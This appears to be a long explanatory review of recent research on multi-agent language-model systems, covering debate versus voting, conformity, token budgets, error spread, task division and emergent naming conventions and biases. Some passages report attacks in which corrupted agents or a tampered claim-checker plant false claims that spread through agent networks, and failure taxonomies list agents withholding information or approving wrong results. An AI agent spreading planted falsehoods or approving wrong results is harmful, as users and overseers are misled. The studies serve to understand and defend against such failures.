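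Debate works better if agents don't abandon right answers. When Choi and colleagues froze each Qwen agent's answer as soon as it was right, the average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. This requires knowing the answers in advance, and some of the gain must come from giving each agent several attempts and stopping at the first success. In a version that needs no answer key, agents kept any answer that matched the majority's. This raised the two-round average from 73.3% to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

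Debate beat voting on professional medical questions when the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. Two rounds of debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of about five questions. On grade-school word problems, agents with a similar mix of roles scored 80.3% with debate and 93.7% with voting.

Discussion also made a group of different models less accurate, even though different models might gain more from each other's answers than copies of one model would. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), an OpenAI model, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B read the same news sources and judged how 1,189 questions from the betting site Kalshi had turned out. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time when the models answered separately, and 76.1% of the time after each had read the other two's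 reasoning and answered again. Among the questions that both methods covered, only the vote without discussion was right on 117, and only the vote after discussion was right on 37.

All three models became less accurate after reading each other's answers. DeepSeek fell from 82.4% to 76.7%, so it must have changed at least 7% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected some wrong answers. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken reasoning that persuaded models to abandon right answers. But no model answered a second time without seeing the others' reasoning, so a request to reconsider might be enough to make a model change a right answer.

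### When agents give way to others

An agent with no useful evidence of its own does better by deferring to others. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) control how much each agent knows. The agents have to name the country of a hidden flag, chosen from 28 with simple stripes or triangles. Each agent sees only a crop covering a sixteenth of the flag's area. Some crops fit only one country, while others fit many.

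To measure conformity, Pavlova and Tanaka gave single agents a crop and an invented history of eight messages, varying how many named the right country and how many a wrong one. When the crop fitted only the right country, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose it even if most of the messages named the wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it less often as the number of false messages rose. When the crop fitted several countries, most of the models chose between the two named in the messages, while GPT-5.4 more often proposed others that fitted the crop.

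The prompt also affects how readily agents defer to each other, and how much they should defer depends on how they communicate. In groups of eight in which everyone saw everyone's current answer, Pavlova and Tanaka varied the instructions from relying mostly on one's own crop to treating the others' answers as strong evidence. The average share of agents that ended with the right country rose from 54% to 81% across this range. In groups of 16 that talked in pairs, accuracy was highest when agents were told to give the messages somewhat more weight than their own crop, and it fell when they trusted the messages more than that. An agent that hears from one other agent at a time can be misled by a few mistaken speakers, whereas one that sees every answer can tell how common each is.

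Following the majority also fails when the majority shares a misconception. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which debates often converged on the majority's opinion even in such cases. This danger is considerable because language models often choose the same wrong answer. An agent that reads five matching answers may treat them as five separate pieces of evidence when together they provide little more evidence than one answer would.

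### Reading leaves less room for thinking

Messages also use up tokens. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, study groups in which each agent has a fixed window of W tokens for everything it reads and writes. If the question takes q tokens, each message takes m and fixed instructions take a further f, an agent in a group of n has

g = W − q − f − (n − 1) × m

tokens left for its own reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on g by limiting how much single agents could write. With too few tokens an agent can't finish a solution and almost always fails. Its accuracy then rises steeply before leveling off.

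They combine this curve with the effective number of votes to predict the best group size. Their index is the difference between the probabilities of the right answer and the most common wrong answer, multiplied by the square root of the effective number of votes. In an invented example, the context window holds 4,000 tokens, the question and instructions take 300, and each message takes 400. An agent with unlimited room would be right 80% of the time, half of all errors are the same wrong answer, and the correlation between errors is 0.4. Each agent's accuracy is 0.8 × g³ / (g³ + 1,000³), the type of curve that Nguyen and colleagues fitted.

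| Agents | Tokens left for thinking | Accuracy of each agent | Effective votes | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 | 78% | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2,900 | 77% | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 72% | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 1,300 | 55% | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 500 | 9% | 2.1 | −0.54 |

The index peaks at four agents. Beyond that, another agent adds almost nothing to the effective number of votes but leaves every agent 400 fewer tokens for reasoning. Five agents that voted without reading each other's answers would keep all 3,700 tokens each and score 0.94. For a five-agent debate to match them, reading would have to raise the agents' accuracy with unlimited room to reason from 80% to about 87%.

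Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets, which gave 980 combinations of model, question set, window and group size. Voting without messages matched or beat debate in 93% of the combinations. The difference was statistically significant in favor of voting in 57% and in favor of debate in only 0.5%, and it was not significant in the other 42.5%. Even a single agent matched or beat the debating group in 47% of the combinations.

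The gap between voting and debate depended heavily on the token limit. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school word problems, voting led by 42 points with 1,200 tokens, or by 13.7 when the researchers left out groups whose messages had used up nearly all the space. With 6,000 tokens the lead was below one point, and it stayed close to zero up to 32,000. With enough room, debate did about as well as voting but took more computation. Nguyen and colleagues also tested directly whether reading a peer's message made an agent more accurate when its room for thinking stayed the same. The effects were small, positive in some cases and negative in others.

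The collapse in large groups depends on each agent's reading and thinking sharing one limit. If each agent has a fixed allowance for thinking regardless of how much it reads, the theory predicts no collapse and that the largest possible group is best. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues in which agents had separate contexts and debate outperformed voting. A developer whose models have plenty of room for both reading and thinking therefore has less reason to worry about this effect than about the cost of the messages and about agents giving up right answers.

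### How one error spreads

An agent can pass on a mistake it read, so how far an error travels depends on who reads whom. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in groups with different message networks and tracked how many agents repeated or relied on it. They then estimated how likely a single message was to pass the claim on.

| Network | Chance that one message passes on the claim | Agents holding the claim at the end |
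|---|---|---|
| Star (all messages go through a central agent) | 0.67 | 100% |
| Mesh (agents exchange messages directly) | 0.37 | 98% |
| Chain of layers | 0.92 | 92% |
| Layers whose members also talk to one another | 0.85 | 82% |

A claim can reach nearly every agent even if each message is unlikely to pass it on. If each message passes on the claim with probability β, an agent that reads messages from k agents holding the claim adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)^k. In the mesh, an agent adopts the claim 37% of the time after reading a message from one such agent, and 90% of the time after reading messages from five. In all four networks, agents dropped the claim at an estimated rate of at most 2.5% per round. The claim therefore spread more slowly in the mesh than through a central agent, but it rarely died out.

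Messages can spread good evidence in the same way. In one Flag Game with eight agents, only a quarter of them ended with the right answer. Pavlova and Tanaka replayed the game for each agent in turn, keeping the same order of speakers and listeners but giving that agent a crop that settled the question. For the six agents whose original crops had been useless, this raised the group's accuracy by 13 to 75 percentage points. The largest gain came from the agent whose information could reach the others soonest. Accuracy rose less in larger groups when the same proportion of agents received decisive crops. Giving them to an eighth of the agents raised accuracy by 40 points in groups of 8 but by about 17 in groups of 128.

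*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) tested whether larger groups spread more false claims. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max and answered factual questions while reading one another's responses. The hallucination rate (the share of claims that were false and unsupported) rose steadily with the number of agents.

| Agents | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
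|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.094 | 83.6% |
| 6 | 0.118 | 81.2% |
| 9 | 0.139 | 78.9% |
| 12 | 0.157 | 76.8% |

But all these groups were under attack. In Jamshidi's six-agent tests, an attacker controlled one or two agents or corrupted the program that checks claims. Jamshidi doesn't give the number of corrupted agents at each group size. If the number grew with the group, the 12-agent group had more sources of false claims as well as more readers. If it was always one, corrupted agents made up a smaller share of the larger groups, and the rise would be stronger evidence that size itself is dangerous.

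Ordinary mistakes didn't build up in the same way. In six-agent groups without an attacker, the hallucination rate stayed at about 0.006 through all five rounds, although another of Jamshidi's tables gives the rate without an attack as 0.018. When an attacker had corrupted the checking program, the rate rose from 0.089 in the first round to 0.164 in the fifth.

Jamshidi also reports a rate of 0.131 for a single agent, higher than for groups of three or six. Jamshidi doesn't specify whether that agent worked under comparable conditions. If it did, adding a few agents reduced false claims even during an attack, and only groups of nine or more did worse than one agent. The shape of the network mattered about as much as the number of agents. Under attack, the rate was 0.091 when agents formed a ring, 0.126 when every agent read all the others, and 0.139 when a few agents had most of the connections.

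### Why a larger group can split

The Flag Game tests the effect of group size without an attacker. Unlike agents in an ordinary debate, its players each hold different evidence, so they can learn from one another. GPT-4o agents were more accurate after talking than before. Pavlova and Tanaka tested groups of 4 to 128 of these agents, running about 40 games at each size. At each step, one randomly chosen agent told another which country it thought was correct and gave a one-sentence reason. The number of exchanges grew in proportion to group size.

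The average share of agents that ended with the right country was highest in groups of 16. It was about the same at 32 and lower at 64 and 128, according to Shaw in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an article from NTT Research, where both researchers work. The way games ended also changed. The ranges below show how the results vary with the share of agents required for a consensus or a split.

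| Agents | Consensus on the right country | Consensus on a wrong country | Split between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Groups of 16 agents agreed on the right country no more often than groups of four. They scored higher because they seldom all agreed on a wrong country, and some members of a split group may still be right. Correct consensus was less common with 128 agents than with 16, but the difference is only about five games, so its size is uncertain. The shift from wrong consensus to splits is much larger.

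Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the shift to the evidence each group happens to hold. In one game, agents saw crops of the French flag. A crop that includes blue rules out Peru, whose flag is red and white, but a crop of only red and white can look like Peru's. Agents with seemingly decisive crops mostly keep their opinion, while those with ambiguous crops copy other agents' answers. The group of four lacked decisive evidence, the group of 16 agreed on France, and the group of 64 split between France and Peru.

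Suppose that 30% of crops point firmly to the right country and 5% to a rival. A group of four has a 76% chance of including at least one agent with firm evidence for the right country, and a 19% chance of including at least one with firm evidence for the rival. With 16 agents, these chances are 99.7% and 56%. With 64, both kinds of agent are almost always present. They can't convert each other, and both keep persuading the undecided agents.

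This explains why large groups split, but not why their average accuracy falls. In the simplest version of Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, if the two kinds of evidence stay in the same proportion, the average share of agents that are right rises with group size and levels off, at 30/35 or 86% in this example. The model produces a peak only when it averages over games whose crops favored the right country to different degrees, and the peak is then at 32 agents instead of 16. They also chose some of the model's settings to make its output resemble the experimental results.

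Pavlova and Tanaka chose speakers and listeners at random. This counts against another explanation, reported in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026), that agents in large groups mostly hear from those who already agree with them. Limited memory is a more plausible contributor. Each agent remembered only its last eight messages, which could include messages from everyone in a group of four but from at most a sixteenth of a group of 128. Pavlova and Tanaka did not vary the memory length, so its effect is unknown.

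Whether 128 agents are worse than 16 or 4 also depends on what happens when the agents end up split. If the developer needs an answer every time, the largest group's lower average accuracy is a disadvantage. But if a person can review the cases where agents disagree, wrong consensus is the greater danger, because there is no disagreement to alert anyone to the error. About three in ten games with four agents ended in wrong consensus, and none with 128 agents did.

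## When dividing a task among agents adds errors

When agents divide a task, one wrong part can spoil the result. In a vote or a debate, the group can still be right when some members are wrong, because every agent works on the whole question. Suppose a job has ten necessary parts, and an agent gets each part wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817, so the job fails about 18% of the time. If a checker corrects 80% of the errors, each part is wrong 0.4% of the time, and the job fails about 4% of the time.

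These figures are the same whether one agent does all ten parts or ten agents do one each. If a team makes more errors than a single agent of the same ability, the extra errors must come from something the division changed. Information may get lost as work passes from one agent to the next. An agent may lack context it would have gained by doing the earlier parts itself, or nobody may check how the parts fit together.

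Even rare handoff errors add up. Suppose ten agents work one after another, and each of the nine handoffs loses something essential 1% of the time. The failure rate then rises from 18% to 25%. It would return to 18% if the agents got only 1.1% of the parts wrong instead of 2%, perhaps because each has a narrower job. If the agents still get 2% wrong but a checker repairs 80% of all errors, including those from handoffs, the team fails 5.6% of the time. That is much better than a single agent without a checker but slightly worse than one with a checker, so a fair comparison should include a checker for both or for neither.

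Each agent also has to understand its instructions. If each of ten agents has an independent 1% chance of misreading them, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. Shared errors weaken a vote, but they help here. If the agents are copies of one model, and either all misread their instructions or all understand them, the chance falls to 1%.

### Which tasks gain from division

Kim and colleagues tested when dividing a task among agents helps by giving six sets of tasks to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model worked alone and in the four kinds of group described earlier: centralized (with a lead agent), decentralized (with debate), hybrid, and independent (with no debate or vote). Most groups had three working agents. One model had become unavailable for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

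| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
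| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Relative to the single agent, success rates ranged from 80.8% higher for centralized groups on financial analysis to 70.0% lower for independent groups in Minecraft. The average change was −0.3% across all six task sets, but about −15% when financial analysis is excluded.

Logs of individual runs help explain the contrast. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took only one step, and all the agents could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed. The extra work produced messages that used up the group's budget.

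On a financial question, a single agent searched for news of a merger, looked briefly at the company's filings and then checked other sources one at a time, but didn't cover enough of them. In a centralized group, one agent researched the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on the company's operations. None had to wait for another's results, and a lead agent combined their findings.

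Difficulty alone does not seem to account for the difference. Kim and colleagues scored each task set's complexity from 0 to 1, and financial analysis (0.407) and Minecraft (0.419) scored almost the same. They attribute the difference to how much each step depends on the one before. However, the scores are weak evidence for this because they were partly based on how badly groups did on each task set.

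The budgets may not have been equal, although Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement. Single agents and centralized groups both solved about 46% of tasks overall, but the single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token. The centralized groups must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, presumably because the matched budget leaves out some messages and repeated context. The extra tokens make the groups' losses in Minecraft more convincing and their gains in financial analysis less convincing.

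### What the figure of 17.2 measures

The "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent groups, mentioned earlier, cannot mean that they failed 17.2 times as many tasks as single agents. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, and 17.2 times that is more than 900%.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failed tasks relative to single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
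| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the larger figures from execution traces, the logs of everything the agents wrote and did. The figures are meant to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figure of 17.2 for independent groups is hard to interpret, because members of these groups never communicate and they recorded no coordination failures in the same analysis. Independent groups failed 1.18 times as many tasks as single agents, within the range of 1.1 to 1.3 given earlier, and the other three kinds of group failed about as many as single agents.

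Trace-level amplification also doesn't reliably show which arrangement works best. Decentralized groups had higher amplification than centralized ones but solved slightly more tasks. When Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 results, amplification did not significantly predict success on its own (p = 0.658, where significance conventionally means below 0.05). It seemed to matter more on tasks that single agents did well.

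The number of agents was not a significant predictor on its own either (p = 0.487). But the analysis covered only groups of three or four agents, so we can't infer from it what happens in larger groups.

### The 45% threshold

The number of agents did matter in combination with how well a single agent performed. In the fitted model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × z,

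where z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when z = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, extra agents should help, and above it they should do harm. As with debate, a stronger agent leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

The position of this threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above. The 260 results also come from only six task sets, and results from the same set tend to be alike. Allowing for this raises the p-value of the 0.236 term from 0.004 to 0.105. It similarly weakens the evidence for another of the paper's patterns, that groups lose more on tasks with many tools. Contrary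 to this pattern, decentralized groups did better than single agents on the office tasks, which had the most tools.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the rule could predict if the best of the four groups would beat the single agent on the bug-fixing and command-line tasks. It was right in 15 of 16 cases. But each case had only 20 tasks, and choosing the best of four results favors the groups. If all five arrangements had a true success rate of 30%, and their results varied independently, the best group would still beat the single agent about 74% of the time. All nine predicted gains occurred, but some may have been due to chance. The predicted losses are better evidence because choosing the best of four groups makes a loss less likely to occur by chance. Six of the seven occurred.

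Web research results from three newer models fit the rule. Success rates rose from 45% with a single agent to 48% with the best group for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash, so groups helped more when the single agent was weaker. But the formula wrongly predicted that hybrid groups would do best with all three models. Centralized or decentralized groups did better each time.

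### A test in customer service

The agents in all these tasks had no user to talk to. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agents ran on GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and several newer models from Google and Alibaba, and GPT-5.2 played the customers. In each team, a lead agent planned and talked to the customer, a second agent worked with the database, and a third advised on company policy. The team's limit on tokens written per conversation was four times the amount that had been enough for the single agent in three-quarters of its conversations.

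The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. Its success rate was 30.5 percentage points lower on average. The rule correctly predicted that the team would lose in the ten combinations where the single agent scored clearly above 45%, but it wrongly predicted gains in two others, where the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Always choosing the single agent would have been right in all 12 of these combinations.

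Running out of tokens accounted for about three-quarters of the average loss. With Gemini 3 Flash at the phone company, the success rate fell from 91.3% for the single agent to 10.7% for the team, which used up its token budget in 68% of conversations. When the limit was removed in the two combinations below 45%, one team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still scored 10 points lower than the single agent.

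Yang and Shi also had one agent plan and review its own actions, under the same token limit as the team, to separate the effect of planning and reviewing from the effect of dividing the work.

| Company and model | Single agent | Single agent that plans and reviews | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| Phone company, GPT-5-nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
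| Airline, GPT-5-nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the phone company, the planning agent did about as well as the ordinary one and clearly better than the team, so planning and reviewing cannot explain most of the team's loss. But the planning agent also had the advantage of seeing the definitions of the database tools, which the team's lead could not see. Of the lead's orders to change a record, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as given. Another 13% named tools that did not exist, and 19% gave the wrong names for a tool's inputs. In a trial of 18 orders, showing the lead the definitions raised the share carried out as given to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this change.

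The experiment therefore shows how much a badly informed lead can lower a team's score, but a better design might lower it much less. The result also depends on which model plays the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the airline's customers, the GPT-5-nano team beat the single agent by 10 points instead of tying with it. The experiment is still a reason to test the 45% rule on the task at hand before using it. Yang and Shi suggest that customer service is hard to divide because the customer reveals information gradually, so the lead can't plan all the parts in advance.

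### What coordination costs as a team grows

Kim and colleagues tested team size separately, with one, three, five, seven and nine agents. Groups running on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. Decentralized groups running on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents, and centralized groups running on that model improved little beyond five. Seven is therefore not the best size for every model.

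Larger groups also need more turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response. From the averages for each arrangement, Kim and colleagues derived a formula for the total number of turns in a group of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten, so doubling the number of agents from three to six nearly triples the number of turns. If every arrangement had 4,800 tokens in total, a single agent would have about 670 tokens for each of its 7.2 turns on average, while ten agents would have only about 30 per turn. Kim and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too few tokens to reason adequately. That is hard to reconcile with the peak at seven, and the figures for larger groups are extrapolated from groups of about three.

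A developer may accept some of this cost in order to finish sooner. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared their programming teams with Amdahl's law, which gives the largest possible speed-up when only part of a job can run in parallel:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is the number of agents. Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one if p is 0.9, 1.7 times if it is 0.5, and 1.2 times if it is 0.2. The teams gained most on the most parallel tasks, as the law predicts, but even there they generally fell short of the limit.

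How a team assigns its work also affects what goes wrong. In a centralized team, a slow agent can hold up everyone who needs its part. In a decentralized team, where agents choose their own work, others can take over from a slow agent, but two agents may change the same file. Mieczkowski and colleagues therefore expected more conflicts and messages in decentralized teams and longer waits in centralized ones.

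### Where teams go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used classification of team failures, with 14 kinds of failure in three categories. They based it on 150 traces, working with expert annotators whose labels agreed closely, and then applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) briefly defines several of the failures, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each category to the point in a project where a check could catch those failures.

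| Category | Examples | Where a check could go |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores explicit instructions | Task and role descriptions |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or carries on without asking about something unclear | Handoffs |
| Task verification | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result | Final check |

The number of failures in each category does not show how many errors come from dividing the task, because a single agent can also ignore instructions or stop too early. Kim and colleagues compared the types of errors made by single agents and by groups. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 8.3% for centralized groups. But groups also made errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misinterpreting each other's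 messages or disagreeing about who does what. These coordination failures occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralized groups, 3.2% in decentralized groups and 12.4% in hybrid groups, which had the most complicated rules for communicating.

Handoffs can fail for reasons as trivial as formatting. *MASLab* (2025) examined errors in AgentVerse, a framework in which a model must first list, in a set format, the agents to recruit. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting errors accounted for 57% of failures on competition mathematics and 53% on a general knowledge test. Newer models are probably better at following formats, but a single agent that answers directly doesn't need this step.

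A correctly formatted handoff can also mislead the next agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that forecast the outcome of a prediction market. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the chain ended with a confident probability. A single forecaster could also be overconfident, but it would have seen how little the search had found.

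Agents may also fail to pass on what they know. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other and had instructions to do so. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Giving the agents an explicit procedure for sharing information roughly doubled the performance of models that had struggled because of limited ability.

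Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not remove team failures, because even capable members can fail in a badly organized team. They studied traces from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. *CooperBench* (2026) tested newer models by having two coding agents each add a feature to the same program, where the features could conflict. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that added both features. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Diyi Yang, the senior author of *CooperBench*, attributes the drop to poor social intelligence rather than poor coding.

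### When the parts can be checked

Teams can catch some errors by checking one another's work. In the centralized, decentralized and hybrid groups that Kim and colleagues tested, factual errors were 22.7% less common than with a single agent. In independent groups, which had no checks, they were 4.6% more common. Yet the three kinds of group with checks solved no more tasks on average than a single agent. Getting more facts right apparently did not make up for the effort the groups spent on coordination or the steps they missed.

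Dividing a task is more likely to help when a program can check each part. *WybeCoder* (2026) generates programs together with proofs that they work as specified, and has a team of agents split each proof into smaller goals and work on them separately. Up to about 1,200 calls to GPT-5, letting the team continue worked better than starting a new attempt from scratch. For agents that worked through the problem in sequence, starting again became better after about 22 calls.

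Dividing a task may also reduce errors when the material is long. The equal-budget comparison described earlier favored single agents, but The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* points out that the theoretical argument for a single agent assumes it uses everything in its context perfectly. Real models often miss things in long texts. If an agent would overlook a clause on page 300 of a contract, giving that section to another agent may prevent more errors than the extra handoff causes.

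## How large populations settle on shared choices

The members of a population can all settle on the same choice, such as one date format or one name for a type of file, even though nothing requires them to agree. Researchers usually study this with choices that have no right answer. Instead of measuring accuracy, they can ask whether the same population would make the same choice if it started again, and whether testing one agent would have predicted that choice.

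### The naming game

Most of these experiments use the naming game, which researchers had already used in mathematical models and in laboratory experiments with people. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random. Each of the two chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice, and then both see both choices. If the words match, both agents gain points, and if not, both lose some. Each agent remembers only its last few encounters, typically five. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population, and the prompt describes only a game between two players, without mentioning a population.

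In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play the game with a list of ten letters. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models. At first several letters were about equally popular and partners seldom matched, but then one letter became dominant. Groups running on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer to agree than the others, which agreed within about 15 rounds, where a round is enough encounters for every agent to play at least once on average. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds.

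If the letters were interchangeable, each should win equally often, but some won much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on "A", because a single agent with no memory nearly always picks "A". With a list of ten letters that left out "A", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no statistically significant preference on their first choice, yet groups of these agents still favored certain letters. This evidence is thin, with only 27 runs for Claude and 20 for Llama 2, and the agents may have had a real preference that didn't reach statistical significance. But Ashery and colleagues found the same pattern in all four models when the list had only two letters.

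### How a group can prefer what its members don't

A group of unbiased agents can develop a bias if the agents react differently to different memories. Suppose that agents choose between X and Y and remember only their latest encounter. An agent that matched its partner repeats its choice, and an agent that failed to match picks Y 60% of the time. Each agent's first choice is equally likely to be X or Y, so a tester who asks new agents to choose will find no bias.

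In the first round, a quarter of the agents match on X, a quarter match on Y, and half fail to match. The share choosing Y in the second round is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. In general, if a share p of a large population chose Y in one round, the share in the next is

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2 × p(1 − p).

The last term is positive as long as both letters are in use, so Y keeps spreading until everyone uses it.

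The population settles on Y even if its members prefer X when asked alone. If agents choose Y 40% of the time on their first move, Y's share rises to 45% in the second round, 50% in the third and 55% in the fourth, and then keeps rising.

Two agents with the same preference for X settle on X slightly more often than on Y, while a large population of identical agents always settles on Y. In the first round, both agents in a pair choose X with probability 0.36 and never change, and both choose Y with probability 0.16. Otherwise they keep trying until they match, which they do on Y 69% of the time. The pair therefore settles on Y with probability 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.69 = 0.49.

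### Bias amplified, created and reversed

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found all of these effects in populations of language models. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, again using copies of one model in each population. Instead of letters, they used eleven pairs of words that earlier research had linked to bias, such as "man" and "woman". Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The populations ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, who wrote about the work for City St George's, University of London.

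A million agents making live calls to a model would cost far too much, so Flint and colleagues replaced the calls with a table of the model's word probabilities. An encounter can go four ways, since the agent and its partner each choose one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five encounters therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. They call this table the model's policy. On an agent's turn, the program looks up that agent's memory in the table and draws a word with the listed probabilities. Once the table exists, adding agents requires no more calls to the model.

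Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the same paper, checked this shortcut against live answers from Phi-4. They used a shorter memory of three encounters and collected 1,000 answers for each of 64 memories. The table and the live answers differed significantly for four memories, when chance alone would produce about three such differences. Live populations also behaved much like simulated ones in the three cases they compared. The table assumes that agents choose before giving reasons, as the prompt required. Agents that reason before choosing might behave differently.

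For groups of 24, Flint and colleagues compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word on which the group settled in each of 1,000 runs. They found three kinds of collective bias in both Llama and GPT-4o groups:

| Word pair | An agent's first choice | The group's choice | Effect on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, Mexican | Leans toward "Mexican" | "Mexican", more often than the first choices would suggest | Amplified |
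| White, African | Neutral | "African" more often than "White" | Created |
| straight, gay | Leans toward "straight" | "gay" more often than "straight" | Reversed |

"Neutral" here means that the probabilities were within one percentage point of 50–50. The direction of a collective bias also depended on the model. Agents of all four models made nearly the same first choices between "her" and "his", but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

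The standard mathematical version of the naming game can't produce all these results. If each agent has a bias that its memories don't alter, the group can only amplify that bias. The group can create or reverse a bias only if the agents' preferences change with what they remember, as in the example with X and Y.

### What changes as the population grows

Flint and colleagues then varied the number of agents. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations settled on "African" when the alternative was "White". The last column, calculated from these shares, is the probability that two separate runs end with the same word.

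| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 52% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 60% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The 2025 version of the paper gave 62.6% for three agents, and the other figures were the same.

With three agents, the result is close to a coin toss because one word gets ahead by luck, fills everyone's memory and wins within a few rounds. With 1,000 agents, lucky matches on one word largely cancel out lucky matches on the other. Both words stay in use for longer, so the agents' slight tendency toward "African" has time to build up.

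The population size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. Llama populations choosing between "short" and "tall" always settled on the same word, even with two agents, while QwQ-32B populations choosing between "Black" and "White" remained partly unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. Size can also change which option the bias favors. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their first choice, and only groups of six or more reversed that preference.

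A large population doesn't always settle, though. When Llama agents chose between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more", the share of runs that reached agreement fell once the population passed a certain size. The finding is therefore that, in a large enough population, every run that reaches agreement settles on the same word.

### When luck decides and when bias does

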